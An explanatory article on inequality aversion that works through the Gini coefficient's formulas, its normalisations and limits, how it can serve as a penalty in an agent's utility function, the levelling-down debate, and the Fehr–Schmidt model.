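# Inequality aversion and the Gini coefficient as a term in an agent's utility function

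## Payoffs, utility functions and the Gini coefficient

Inequality aversion is a preference for outcomes in which people's payoffs are closer together. A payoff is what a person or other agent receives from an outcome, such as money, goods or points in a game, leaving aside any concern for fairness. Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the simplest models, that number depends only on the agent's own payoff. For an inequality-averse agent, it also depends on other people's payoffs.

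If four people receive 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of some good, an agent that looks only at the total of 20 is indifferent between this outcome, one in which everybody gets 5, and one in which a single person gets all 20. The person with 6, if purely selfish, does not care how the other 14 are divided. An inequality-averse agent prefers (5, 5, 5, 5) to (2, 4, 6, 8) and (2, 4, 6, 8) to (0, 0, 0, 20), and may accept a smaller total for a more even split. Its utility function needs a measure of inequality to specify how much smaller a total it will accept.

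The Gini coefficient, written G, is the best-known measure of inequality. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced it in 1912, and governments mostly use it to measure income inequality within countries. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. Among the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it ranged from about 0.25 in Denmark to 0.48 in Mexico in 2008–2009, after taxes and transfers. Using it in one agent's utility function raises questions about the payoffs that rarely arise in national statistics.

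### Computing the coefficient

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the payoffs of n people and μ for their mean. Draw one person at random, put them back, draw again, and note the gap between the two payoffs. The average of that gap over all possible draws is the mean absolute difference, or MD. G is MD divided by twice the mean. Written out in full, as in Sethi (2023), in *Notes on the Gini Coefficient*, the formula is

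G = (1 / 2μn²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the double sum runs over every ordered pair, including each person paired with themselves.

For (2, 4, 6, 8), the six pairs of different people have gaps of 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2, totaling 20. The double sum includes each pair twice, once in each order, and the four self-pairs add nothing, so it equals 40. Dividing by the 16 ordered pairs gives an MD of 2.5. The mean payoff is 5, so G = 2.5 / (2 × 5) = 0.25.

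Sorting the payoffs first gets rid of the absolute values. With x₁ the lowest payoff and xₙ the highest,

G = (1 / μn²) × Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ

The weight on the payoff at rank i is 2i − n − 1, because that payoff enters with a plus sign in the i − 1 comparisons with people below it and with a minus sign in the n − i comparisons with people above it. In the example the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the sum is −6 − 4 + 6 + 24 = 20, and 20 / 80 is again 0.25. Each weight depends on the other payoffs. The payoff of 6, for instance, has a weight of +1 only because two people are below it and one is above. An agent therefore cannot work out G from its own payoff and the group's mean alone, and an agent that knows only some of the payoffs has to estimate G, with some error.

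Textbooks usually introduce G with the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total that goes to the poorest fraction of the group. In the example, the poorest quarter has 10% of the total, the poorest half 30%, and the poorest three quarters 60%. Joining those points with straight lines gives a curve with an area of 0.375 beneath it. Under perfect equality, the curve would be a diagonal with an area of 0.5 beneath it. G is the difference between the two areas, 0.125, divided by 0.5, which gives 0.25.

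Amartya Sen gave the sum of gaps a psychological interpretation, which Stark (2024) takes up in *A Note on Sen’s Representation of the Gini Coefficient*. Suppose that in every pair, the person with less suffers "depression" in proportion to the gap. The person with 2 is behind the others by 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, the person with 4 by 6, the person with 6 by 2, and the person with 8 by nothing. The sum is 20. Dividing it by the number of people and then by the total payoff gives G. On this interpretation, G already adds up something that individuals might mind, so it is closely connected to the Fehr–Schmidt model, a utility function that subtracts penalties for being behind others and for being ahead of them.

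### How G responds when payoffs change

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves G unchanged. For example, (20, 40, 60, 80) also has a G of 0.25, because MD and the mean have both grown tenfold. Adding the same positive number to every payoff leaves MD unchanged but lowers G. The paper *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* classifies inequality measures by the changes that leave them unaltered. Measures like G are relative, measures like MD are absolute, and others lie in between. The choice among them is partly ethical. If everybody's payoff rises a thousandfold, the richest person in the example goes from 6 units ahead of the poorest to 6,000 ahead, and a penalty on MD grows a thousandfold while a penalty on G stays the same.

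A Pigou–Dalton transfer, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moves some payoff from a better-off person to a worse-off one, keeps the total the same and leaves the giver better off than the recipient. Every such transfer lowers G. If the person with 8 gives one unit to the person with 2, the payoffs become (3, 4, 6, 7), MD drops to 1.75 and G to 0.175. By the rank formula, moving d units from rank j down to rank i lowers G by 2(j − i)d / μn², provided the ranking stays the same.

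That expression depends on the number of places between giver and receiver, but not on how poor the receiver is. Moving half a unit from the person with 8 to the person with 6 lowers G by 0.0125, and so does moving half a unit from the person with 4 to the person with 2. Sethi reports that the economist Dominique Thon made this property, "equidistance", one of four axioms that together single out G. Someone who thinks a transfer matters more when it reaches the poorest people will have to represent that in another part of the utility function.

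A transfer is defined as keeping the total fixed, but this is often impossible when software agents divide indivisible goods, the problem Endriss (2013) studies in *Reduction of Economic Inequality in Combinatorial Domains*. For example, agents with utilities of (3, 32, 4) may have no allocation that gives them (13, 13, 13). Endriss therefore counts as a transfer any move that narrows the gap between two agents without lowering their joint total. Under this looser definition, G can rise. In a group with 2, 4, 6 and 8, raising the top two to 20 each closes the gap between them but increases G from 0.25 to 0.38, because both are now further ahead of the other two.

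With n people and no negative payoffs, G cannot exceed (n − 1)/n, so its maximum is 0.75 for the four people, reached when one of them takes all 20 units, and only 0.5 for a group of two. The maximum is below 1 because the average includes self-pairs, in which each person is compared with themselves and the difference is zero. Excluding them and dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n² gives a second version, G′, which equals G × n/(n − 1). G′ is one third for (2, 4, 6, 8) and 1 whenever one person has everything. Gini's own writings contain both versions, and Sethi concludes that there is no uniquely correct Gini coefficient.

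Ray (2023), in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient”*, thinks G is the better measure. Copying every person in a group, along with their payoff, should leave inequality unchanged, and only G meets this condition. G′ also rates a pair in which one person owns everything as equally unequal to a million people of whom one owns everything, and as more unequal than a million people of whom two share everything, which Ray finds absurd. Bowles and Carlin (2023), in *Axioms and Intuitions about Societal Inequality*, reply that inequality is a relation between people, so a person's equality with themselves should not be counted. In a group of one rich and one poor person, the only pairing is between unequals, but with two of each, a third of all pairings are between equals. Bowles and Carlin think that people in the larger group experience less inequality, and G′ accordingly falls from 1 to 2/3.

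The choice between G and G′ matters little for an agent whose group never changes size, because the two then differ by a constant factor, which adjusting the weight on the penalty can offset. The choice does matter once people can join or leave, and for anyone comparing numbers across papers, particularly for small groups. In Bowles and Carlin's three-person example, with wealth of 10, 4 and 3, one version gives 0.275 and the other 0.412. Endriss normalises in yet another way and would get 0.2 for (2, 4, 6, 8).

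### What the payoffs have to be like

Because G divides by the mean, it depends on where zero is. Shifting all four payoffs in the example by the same amount leaves every gap alone and changes G drastically:

| Shift | Payoffs | Mean | MD | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | (102, 104, 106, 108) | 105 | 2.5 | 0.012 |
| none | (2, 4, 6, 8) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| −2 | (0, 2, 4, 6) | 3 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| −4 | (−2, 0, 2, 4) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
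| −5 | (−3, −1, 1, 3) | 0 | 2.5 | undefined |
| −6 | (−4, −2, 0, 2) | −1 | 2.5 | −1.25 |

Suppose the four people in the first row each had savings of 100 before they received anything. An agent that computes G over the new payoffs gets 0.25, while an agent that computes it over total wealth gets a value close to zero. Both calculations are correct, so whoever writes the utility function has to decide whether a payoff of zero means that a person has nothing or only that they received nothing new.

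No such decision is available for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent how a person chooses among gambles. If a set of these numbers predicts someone's choices, you can multiply them all by a positive constant and add another constant, and the new set will predict the same choices, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The preferences fix neither a zero nor a unit. All six rows of the table could describe the same four people with the same preferences, so G over such utilities is undefined until somebody adds more information.

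Utilities also lack a common unit, which is a separate problem because each person's scale can be stretched independently of everyone else's. Multiplying the first person's numbers by 4 changes the group to (8, 4, 6, 8), which brings G to 0.13 and makes the poorest person one of the two richest. MD changes too, although it is unaffected when everyone's zero shifts by the same amount. So G needs payoffs in a common unit with a meaningful zero, and MD needs at least the common unit. Money and quantities of a single good meet both requirements. Endriss applies the coefficient to utilities after setting every agent's utility for an empty bundle of goods to zero. This fixes the zero, but a common unit still requires assuming that one agent's 5 is worth as much as another's.

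Negative payoffs cause problems even when the zero point is not in dispute, as when a business loses money or a household owes more than it owns. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, show that G can then exceed 1 and can no longer be read as a share of the greatest possible inequality. If debts have no limit, there is no greatest possible inequality, because one can always move another unit from the poorest person to the richest. They also have to assume a positive total. With a total of zero the formula divides by zero, and with a negative total G is negative, so a utility function that subtracts a penalty proportional to G would reward the agent for inequality.

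The usual ways of handling negative incomes discard a lot of information. A post by Nick (2007) to Statalist, a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, reproduces an example from Chen, Tsaur and Rhai (1982). Ten households have incomes of −500, −300, −300, −100, 200, 300, 300, 400, 500 and 500, which gives a G of 1.94. Replacing negative values with zero, a common practice that the OECD has recommended, lowers G to 0.5. Dropping the households with negative incomes, another common practice, leaves six fairly similar incomes and a G of 0.17. De Battisti and colleagues prove that the three values always come in this order. Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed a correction that enlarges the denominator to keep the result between 0 and 1, but De Battisti and colleagues consider it ad hoc because it does not measure inequality against any extreme case. They prefer to keep the ordinary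 G and treat it as a measure of spread relative to the mean.

The Gini coefficient G is normally computed over payoffs, before anyone's concern for fairness enters. This avoids a circular definition. If G were computed over utilities that already include a dislike of inequality, G would depend on the utilities and the utilities would depend on G. Suppose that each of the four people has a utility equal to their payoff minus 4 × G, where G is the Gini coefficient of those same utilities. Everyone subtracts the same amount, so MD is still 2.5, while the mean falls to 5 − 4G. The definition becomes G = 2.5 / (10 − 8G), which has two solutions, about 0.35 and about 0.90. If the multiplier is 6 instead of 4, the equation has no real solution.

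### Unequal, unfair, and by whose standard

G measures inequality, meaning differences in payoffs, rather than inequity, which means unfairness. If the four people worked 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours, many would call (2, 4, 6, 8) fair and (5, 5, 5, 5) unfair, but G is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second because it doesn't account for the hours worked. Choosing a different payoff sometimes solves this. If the payoff is the amount received per hour worked, the first outcome becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) and its G is 0. The literature uses "inequality" and "inequity" loosely. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt called their 1999 model a theory of inequity aversion, although it uses only differences in payoffs and treats equal payoffs as fair.

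"Inequality aversion" has two meanings. It can describe a person who is bothered by unequal payoffs and will pay to reduce them, which experiments can test for. It can also be a parameter in a social welfare function, which an imagined planner uses to rank outcomes for a whole society. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021) use the second meaning in *Inequality aversion for climate policy* and say that research on people's preferences, including Fehr and Schmidt's, has no bearing on their topic. Their parameter, η, belongs to a welfare function from the economist Anthony Atkinson that doesn't include the Gini coefficient. η sets how much total consumption the planner would give up for a more equal distribution. For example, if a dollar is transferred from someone with $5,000 to someone with $1,000 and part of it is lost on the way, a planner with η at 1 approves as long as about 20 cents arrive.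 With η at 2, about 4 cents is enough.

A person may favour steep redistribution as a matter of justice and feel no discomfort at a neighbour's larger house, or the other way round, so neither kind of aversion can stand in for the other. Some researchers have nevertheless tried to connect the two. Bowles and Carlin suggest that the aversion measured in a population could be used to judge how that population's wealth is distributed. Del Campo and colleagues collect 435 estimates of η from 24 studies, most of which infer the value that would justify tax systems, foreign aid or survey answers. The estimates mostly fall between one and two for policies within a country and below one for foreign aid. Del Campo and colleagues concede that inferring ethics from existing policy is a "heroic assumption", since the policies may be bad ones.

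## Writing an inequality penalty into a utility function

The simplest way to make a selfish agent averse to inequality is to subtract a multiple of G from its own payoff. The utility function of person i is then

Uᵢ = xᵢ − λG

where λ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 4, inequality costs each of the four people with payoffs of (2, 4, 6, 8) one unit, leaving them with utilities of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The poorest person loses as much as the richest. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, by contrast, the penalty depends on how far the agent itself is behind or ahead.

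Other people's payoffs enter this function only through G, so the agent doesn't care how much others have as long as G stays the same. G is 0.25 for both (2, 4, 6, 8) and (6, 12, 18, 24), so an agent with 6 is indifferent between being second-richest in the first group and poorest in the second. The agent's generosity also depends on the size of the group. In the first group, the richest person gains from giving a little to the poorest only if λ is above 13.3. In a group of a thousand with the same mean, λ would have to be above about 2,500, because one person's payoff hardly affects G.

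An agent that divides goods among other people and has no stake of its own can use the mean payoff instead:

U = μ − λG

With λ at 5, (2, 4, 6, 8) has a value of 5 − 1.25 = 3.75, so the agent would rather give everybody 4. If we count the same goods in tenths of a unit, the unequal outcome becomes (20, 40, 60, 80), with a value of 50 − 1.25 = 48.75, and the equal one has a value of 40. The agent now prefers the unequal outcome, although only the unit has changed. Using a smaller unit raises the mean but leaves G the same, so λ has to be converted along with the payoffs. Conversion doesn't help if the group really becomes ten times richer, because an agent with a fixed λ then cares much less about inequality than before.

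### Multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient

Making the penalty proportional to the mean removes this problem. Amartya Sen proposed the best-known version, μ(1 − G), in the 1970s. *Relation between a social welfare function and the Gini index* (Sheshinski, 1972) had already connected G to a welfare function. *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity* (Amiel and Cowell, 1997) writes that function as n²μ(1 − G). If the group size is fixed, n² is a constant, so the two functions rank all outcomes identically.

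Sheshinski's version equals the sum, over every ordered pair of people, of the smaller of their two payoffs. For (2, 4, 6, 8) that sum is 60. Dividing it by the number of pairs, 16, gives 3.75, which is Sen's 5 × (1 − 0.25). Sen's function is therefore the average payoff of the poorer of two people drawn at random with replacement.

The value 3.75 is also the payoff that, if everyone received it, the agent would find exactly as good as (2, 4, 6, 8). On this reading, the inequality is as bad to the agent as losing a quarter of the mean payoff. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* also interprets G as the share of mean income lost because incomes are unequal.

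Not every agent will want to give up a quarter of the mean for equality. The general form has an inequality weight, κ:

U = μ(1 − κG)

An agent with κ = 0 considers only the mean, and κ = 1 gives Sen's function. For the four people the value is 5 − 1.25κ, so an agent with κ = 0.5 would accept an equal payoff of 4.375 each in place of the unequal payoffs. If all the options have the same mean, any positive κ produces the same ranking, and so does any positive λ in μ − λG. The size of the weight can change the ranking only when a more equal option has a lower mean.

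Multiplying G by the mean also removes the division by μ. Since G is MD divided by 2μ, μG is half of MD, and the utility function is μ − κMD/2. This function remains well defined when the mean is zero or negative. Adding the same amount to every payoff raises the value of every option by that amount, so the agent's choices don't depend on where zero is set. The function μ − λG lacks both properties.

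### The weight on each person's payoff

Sorting the payoffs from lowest to highest shows what κ does to each person. Substituting the rank formula for G into μ(1 − κG) gives

U = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (κ/n²) Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ

and collecting the terms for each person gives

U = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = (1/n)[1 − κ(2i − n − 1)/n]

The utility function is a weighted average in which the i-th poorest person has the weight wᵢ. With κ at 1 and four people, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Applied to (2, 4, 6, 8), they give (14 + 20 + 18 + 8)/16 = 3.75. The weights always add up to 1, and κ determines how steeply they fall:

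| κ | Poorest | Second | Third | Richest | Value of (2, 4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 4.375 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 3.75 |
| 4/3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 2.5 |

The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the agent trades one person's payoff for another's. With κ at 1, one unit for the poorest person is worth seven for the richest, so the agent will transfer a small amount from the richest to the poorest as long as more than a seventh of it arrives. With κ at 0.5, more than five elevenths must arrive.

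### When the penalty breaks the Pareto principle

According to the Pareto principle, raising someone's payoff while lowering nobody's makes the outcome better. The utility function violates this principle in the last row of the table. With κ at 2, raising the richest person's payoff from 8 to 9 lowers the agent's utility from 2.5 to 2.375, so the agent would accept some loss to prevent it.

The richest person's weight is (1/n)[1 − κ(n − 1)/n], which is negative once κ exceeds n/(n − 1). This threshold is 2 for a group of two and 4/3 for a group of four, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. An agent with κ = 1.2 therefore satisfies the Pareto principle in a group of four but violates it in a group of seven. In a very large population, κ = 2 gives a negative weight to everyone in the top quarter. With G′, the version of the coefficient that leaves out self-pairs, the threshold is exactly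 1 for any group size, which is a practical reason to prefer G′ when people may join or leave.

For the form μ − λG, the threshold depends on the payoffs. Raising the 8 in (2, 4, 6, 8) to 9 lifts the mean by 0.25 and G by 1/42, so the agent counts the change as a loss if λ exceeds 10.5. For a very small raise, the threshold is μ / [(n − 1)/n − G], which is 10 here. If all four payoffs are a tenth as large, this threshold falls to 1. Any positive λ will therefore exceed the threshold when payoffs are small enough. For example, an agent with λ = 5 assigns (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) a value of 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75, so it would prefer everyone to have 0.1, even though that at least halves every payoff.

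An agent that maximises its own payoff minus λG violates the principle at any positive λ. If the person with 8 goes up to 9, G rises and the person with 6 gains nothing to offset the penalty. This is a serious defect in an agent that decides what others receive, though it may not be one in a model of how people behave, since people can resent a neighbour's good fortune.

Amiel and Cowell give a test for any function that depends only on the mean and G. If the richest person in a large population receives a gain that raises the mean by 1%, then 1 − G falls by about 1%. A function that respects the Pareto principle must rank this change as an improvement. Sheshinski's function passes, as do log μ − G and μ/(1 + G). The function log μ − G also solves the problem of units, because multiplying every payoff by ten adds the same constant to the value of every option.

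The function μ(1 − G)/(1 + G), which the economists John Chipman and Camilo Dagum each used, can fall when one person's income rises and nobody else's changes. In Amiel and Cowell's example, three people have incomes of 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500, which gives a value of 3,579. Raising the top income to 4,600 reduces the value to 3,572. This problem isn't obvious from the formula, so anyone who invents a new combination of the mean and G ought to check for it.

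The threshold also limits how averse to inequality an agent can be. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) compares a population in which everyone has a well-being of 150 with one in which half have 200 and half have some lower level N. Each extra unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it. Parfit asks how low N must be for the equal population to be better, and finds the question hard for values between about 120 and 150. He argues that if both equality and the sum of benefits matter, there is no principled way to weigh one against the other.

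Choosing κ answers Parfit's question by stipulation. With κ at 0.5, the agent prefers the equal population whenever N is below 120, and with κ at 1, whenever N is below 133. Someone who prefers it even when N is 140 needs a κ above 4/3, but in a large population that would make the agent treat some people's gains as losses. Avoiding this requires a different set of weights.

### The levelling-down objection

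Suppose a disaster reduces (2, 4, 6, 8) to (2, 2, 2, 2). Three people are worse off and nobody is better off, but G falls from 0.25 to 0. An agent with κ at 1 still regards the disaster as bad, since its utility drops from 3.75 to 2. However, the inequality penalty falls from 1.25 to 0, so the agent counts the disaster as an improvement in that one respect.

Parfit's levelling-down objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be in one way a change for the better, however it happens. It would then be in one way better if the sighted lost their eyes, even if this did nothing for the blind. Many people find that impossible to believe. Parfit directs the objection at "telic" egalitarians, who think that inequality makes outcomes worse. "Deontic" egalitarians object only to the injustice of treating people unequally, so they see no improvement when a disaster that nobody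 caused removes inequality by making people worse off. An agent whose utility depends only on payoffs cannot hold the deontic view, because it cannot distinguish an injustice from an accident.

The usual reply is that equality is one value among several. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but he denies that anybody should therefore be blinded: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other values also have terrible implications when pursued alone. Maximising total well-being could require torturing an innocent person to make enough other people very slightly happier, but few conclude that well-being is worthless.

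This reply explains why a sensible egalitarian wouldn't level down, but Parfit had already granted that they wouldn't. The objection is to the claim that levelling down is good in any respect. Parfit (2012) adds that a moral theory can reach the right overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

Temkin therefore attacks the assumption behind the objection, which is that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect if it is worse for no one. In his example, sinners come to fare better than saints, while the saints fare just as well as before. Temkin thinks this is worse as a matter of justice, even though it is worse for no one. The dispute comes down to conflicting intuitions about such cases, because anyone who agrees with Temkin has to give up the assumption and can no longer use it against equality, while anyone who sees nothing wrong with the sinners'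 good fortune can keep it.

The objection is weaker against an agent with positive rank weights. The function μ(1 − G) can be written as a mean with a penalty for inequality, or as 7/16 of the lowest payoff plus 5/16 of the next and so on. The second version has no term for inequality, and none of its terms increases when everyone falls to 2. Both versions lead to the same choices. Someone could adopt the second because they think the relatively worse off have a stronger claim, without thinking inequality is bad in itself. Fleurbaey's *Equality versus Priority* (2015) likewise argues for separating the content of a social preference from the reasons for holding it.

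The levelling-down objection concerns the reasons for penalizing inequality, but an agent's choices depend only on its utility function. An agent whose weights are all positive will never choose to level down. If any weight is negative, the agent will sometimes do so, and appealing to a plurality of values doesn't make that easier to accept.

Parfit's own alternative is the Priority View, or prioritarianism, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are in absolute terms. People at high altitudes would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian gives extra weight to a person with a payoff of 2 because 2 is low, whatever others have. A simple prioritarian function adds up the square roots of everyone's payoffs. An extra unit then adds more at 2 than at 8, every gain increases the total, and the function has no inequality term.

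The philosopher Ingmar Persson has argued that prioritarians face the levelling-down objection too. As the survey *Prioritarianism* (2014) explains, levelling down removes the benefits with the least moral value, which raises the average value of those that remain. If the moral value of each person's welfare is its square root, the fall from (2, 4, 6, 8) to (2, 2, 2, 2) raises the average value of a unit of welfare from 0.43 to 0.71. But the total value drops from 8.7 to 5.7, and a prioritarian who cares about the total has no reason to welcome a higher average.

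Temkin takes a different argument from Persson. Prioritarians believe that an outcome improves more when a given benefit goes to someone worse off, although nobody receives a larger benefit. So they too judge outcomes by something besides how much people gain or lose, but this doesn't commit them to seeing anything good in levelling down.

Egalitarians and prioritarians may still rank outcomes the same way. Temkin and the philosopher John Broome think the two views lead to different rankings, but Fleurbaey disagrees. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, also finds little reason to keep egalitarian and prioritarian measures apart. The Gini form does differ from a sum of square roots, though. If the person with 2 moves up to 5, the person with 4 becomes the poorest, and with κ at 1 their weight rises from 5/16 to 7/16 although their own payoff is unchanged.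 A prioritarian would keep that weight the same. Because weights can shift this way, the Gini form is not separable, so the payoffs of people unaffected by a choice can still influence it.

### What the Gini coefficient commits an agent to

An agent can penalise inequality using measures other than G, and these can rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose an agent can rearrange (2, 4, 6, 8) in one of two ways. Under plan A, the richest person gives one unit to the second-poorest, leaving (2, 5, 6, 7). Under plan B, the richest person gives one unit to the second-richest and the second-poorest gives one to the poorest, leaving (3, 3, 7, 7). Both plans keep the mean at 5.

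| Criterion | Plan A: (2, 5, 6, 7) | Plan B: (3, 3, 7, 7) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.20 | tie |
| Variance | 3.5 | 4 | A |
| Atkinson index, η = 1 | 0.095 | 0.083 | B |
| Generalised Gini, weights 8/15, 4/15, 2/15, 1/15 | 3.67 | 3.80 | B |
| Maximin (lowest payoff) | 2 | 3 | B |

The first three rows measure inequality, so lower numbers are better, while the last two measure the value of the outcome. The measures rank the plans differently because the plans' Lorenz curves cross. The poorest quarter has a larger share under plan B, but the poorest half has a larger share under plan A. Atkinson (1970) showed that if the Lorenz curves of two distributions with the same mean don't cross, everyone who favours transfers from richer to poorer can agree on which is better. If they do cross, the ranking depends on how much weight a measure gives to transfers in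 different parts of the distribution.

G is the same for both plans because its rank weights fall in equal steps. Compared with plan A, plan B gives the poorest person one unit more, the second-poorest two units less and the third-poorest one unit more. With weights of 7/16, 5/16 and 3/16, the weighted changes sum to (7 − 10 + 3)/16 = 0. An agent that uses G must be indifferent between the plans whatever its κ, because raising κ makes the steps larger but keeps them equal.

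Generalised Gini functions drop this restriction. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized Gini inequality indices*, studies weighted sums of the ranked payoffs in which the weights must only never rise from poorest to richest. In the table, each person's weight is half that of the person just below them, which puts enough emphasis on the poorest to favour plan B. Weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 would favour plan A, because the weight drops only between the second person and the third. If every weight is positive, the function respects the Pareto principle, and the weight on the poorest can be as close to 1 as the designer likes. Someone who answered 140 to Parfit's question can therefore use these functions without giving anyone a negative weight.

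Maximin is the extreme case, in which the poorest person has all the weight. It treats (2, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 6, 8) as equally good, so it is indifferent to levelling down. At the opposite extreme, everyone has equal weight, which gives the mean. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, uses a game inspired by the philosopher John Rawls to place the functions in between. One player designs a world, and an opponent then decides whose life the designer will have to live. An opponent with a free choice always picks the worst-off person, so the designer should follow maximin. Different restrictions on the opponent yield the mean, the generalised Gini functions and the family to which Atkinson's belongs. Sen's function, for instance, corresponds to an opponent who must draw two people at random and choose the poorer.

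In all these rank-based functions, the weights don't depend on how far apart the payoffs are. If the four payoffs are 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, an agent with κ at 1 still values a small gain to the poorest person seven times as much as the same gain to the richest. It would take from the person with 5.2 and give to the person with 4.9 even if almost six sevenths of the amount disappeared on the way, as long as the ranking stayed the same. It would accept the same rate of loss if the richest person had a million. This is hard to defend if the reason for helping the poorest is that they are in need.

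The Atkinson index weights people by the level of their payoff. With η at 1, it compares the geometric mean of the payoffs with the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of (2, 4, 6, 8) is 4.43, so the index is 0.11 and the inequality penalty is 11% of the mean payoff. Raising η to 2 increases the penalty to 23%. With η at 1, an agent accepts a small transfer from someone with 5.2 to someone with 4.9 only if at least 94% of it arrives, but for a transfer from someone with 8 to someone with 2, 25% is enough. The handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls this property transfer sensitivity, meaning that a transfer affects the index more when it takes place among the poor. The matching utility function, the mean times one minus the index, respects the Pareto principle at every η if all payoffs are positive.

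Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, also depends on levels, but in a different way. The effect of a small transfer is proportional to the gap between giver and receiver, whether the two are rich or poor. Plan A moves its unit across a gap of 4, while plan B moves two units across gaps of 2, and the wider gap counts for more. If an agent maximises the mean minus some multiple of the variance, further gains to anyone far enough above the mean lower the agent's utility. With a multiplier of 0.1, the threshold is 5 units above the mean.

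The Atkinson index is a relative measure, like G, while variance is an absolute one. Temkin compares a population in which some people are at level 10 and others at 20 with one in which they are at 1,000 and 2,000. He finds it hard to deny that the second is more unequal, since the gap is 1,000 instead of 10. An agent that measures inequality by G has to deny this. But its penalty can still depend on the absolute gap if the utility function multiplies G by the mean. If half of the population is at each level, μ − λG subtracts λ/6 in both cases, while μ(1 − κG) subtracts 2.5κ in the first and 250κ in the second.

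Weighting by level has its own drawback, because levels require a zero. With η at 1 or more, a single payoff of zero brings the value of the whole outcome down to zero, so that (0, 10, 10, 10) is no better than (0, 0, 0, 0), and negative payoffs are not allowed. Rank weights work for any payoffs in a common unit. The economist Norihito Sakamoto shows that a ranking of outcomes must be a weighted sum of people's well-being if it obeys the Pareto principle, is continuous, and stays the same when everyone's well-being is rescaled by a common factor or shifted by a common amount. The weights may vary from one outcome to another, as rank weights do when people change places. An agent that can compare gains and losses between people but has no meaningful zero can therefore use μ(1 − κG), but not Atkinson's form.

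## The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion

The Fehr–Schmidt model starts from the agent's own payoff and subtracts penalties for being behind or ahead of others, whereas an agent that maximises μ(1 − κG) treats its own payoff like anyone else's. Fehr and Schmidt proposed the model in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) to explain why people who turn down unfair offers or pay to punish cheats in some laboratory games behave in others as if they cared only about money.

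### The utility function and its two weights

For person i in a group of n, the utility function is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other n − 1 people. The first sum adds up how far i is behind everyone who has more, and the second how far i is ahead of everyone who has less. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sums into averages, so α multiplies i's average shortfall and β multiplies i's average lead. The weights can differ from person to person. If all four people with payoffs of (2, 4, 6, 8) have α = 1 and β = 0.6, their utilities are:

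| Payoff | Average shortfall | Average lead | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2 | 4.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 5.6 |

The poorest person has a negative utility, so they would rather everyone got nothing.

Each person minds only the gaps between themselves and others. If the person with 4 gives one unit to the person with 2, G falls from 0.25 to 0.225, but the people with 6 and 8 are no happier, because their total lead over the other two is unchanged. Such an agent may prefer the outcome with the higher G. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2001) gives an example in which a person who gets 12 either way chooses whether two others get 11 and 2 or 5 and 4. G is higher in the first case (0.267 against 0.254), but the chooser's average lead is smaller (5.5 against 7.5),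 so a Fehr–Schmidt agent picks the first.

β determines how generous a person is when ahead. In the two-person case, if the person with more gives the other a dollar, the gap narrows by two dollars, which is worth 2β to the giver. Someone with β = 0.5 is therefore indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away. Someone with β = 1 would be willing to burn a dollar just to be one dollar less ahead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible and require β to be below 1.

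Fehr and Schmidt put no upper limit on α. Suppose that a person who is behind can give up one dollar to lower the other's payoff by d dollars. The gap narrows by d − 1, so this is worth doing if α(d − 1) exceeds 1, that is, if d exceeds (1 + α)/α. Someone with α = 1 will give up the dollar only if the other person loses more than two dollars, while someone with α = 4 will do it if the other loses more than $1.25. Some people in bargaining experiments seem to have an α that high.

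The other two restrictions are that β is at least 0 and no larger than α. The first rules out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but argue that including them would hardly change the outcomes of the games they study. The second means that a given gap bothers a person at least as much when they are behind as when they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt support this with experiments by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank divisions of money between themselves and one other person.

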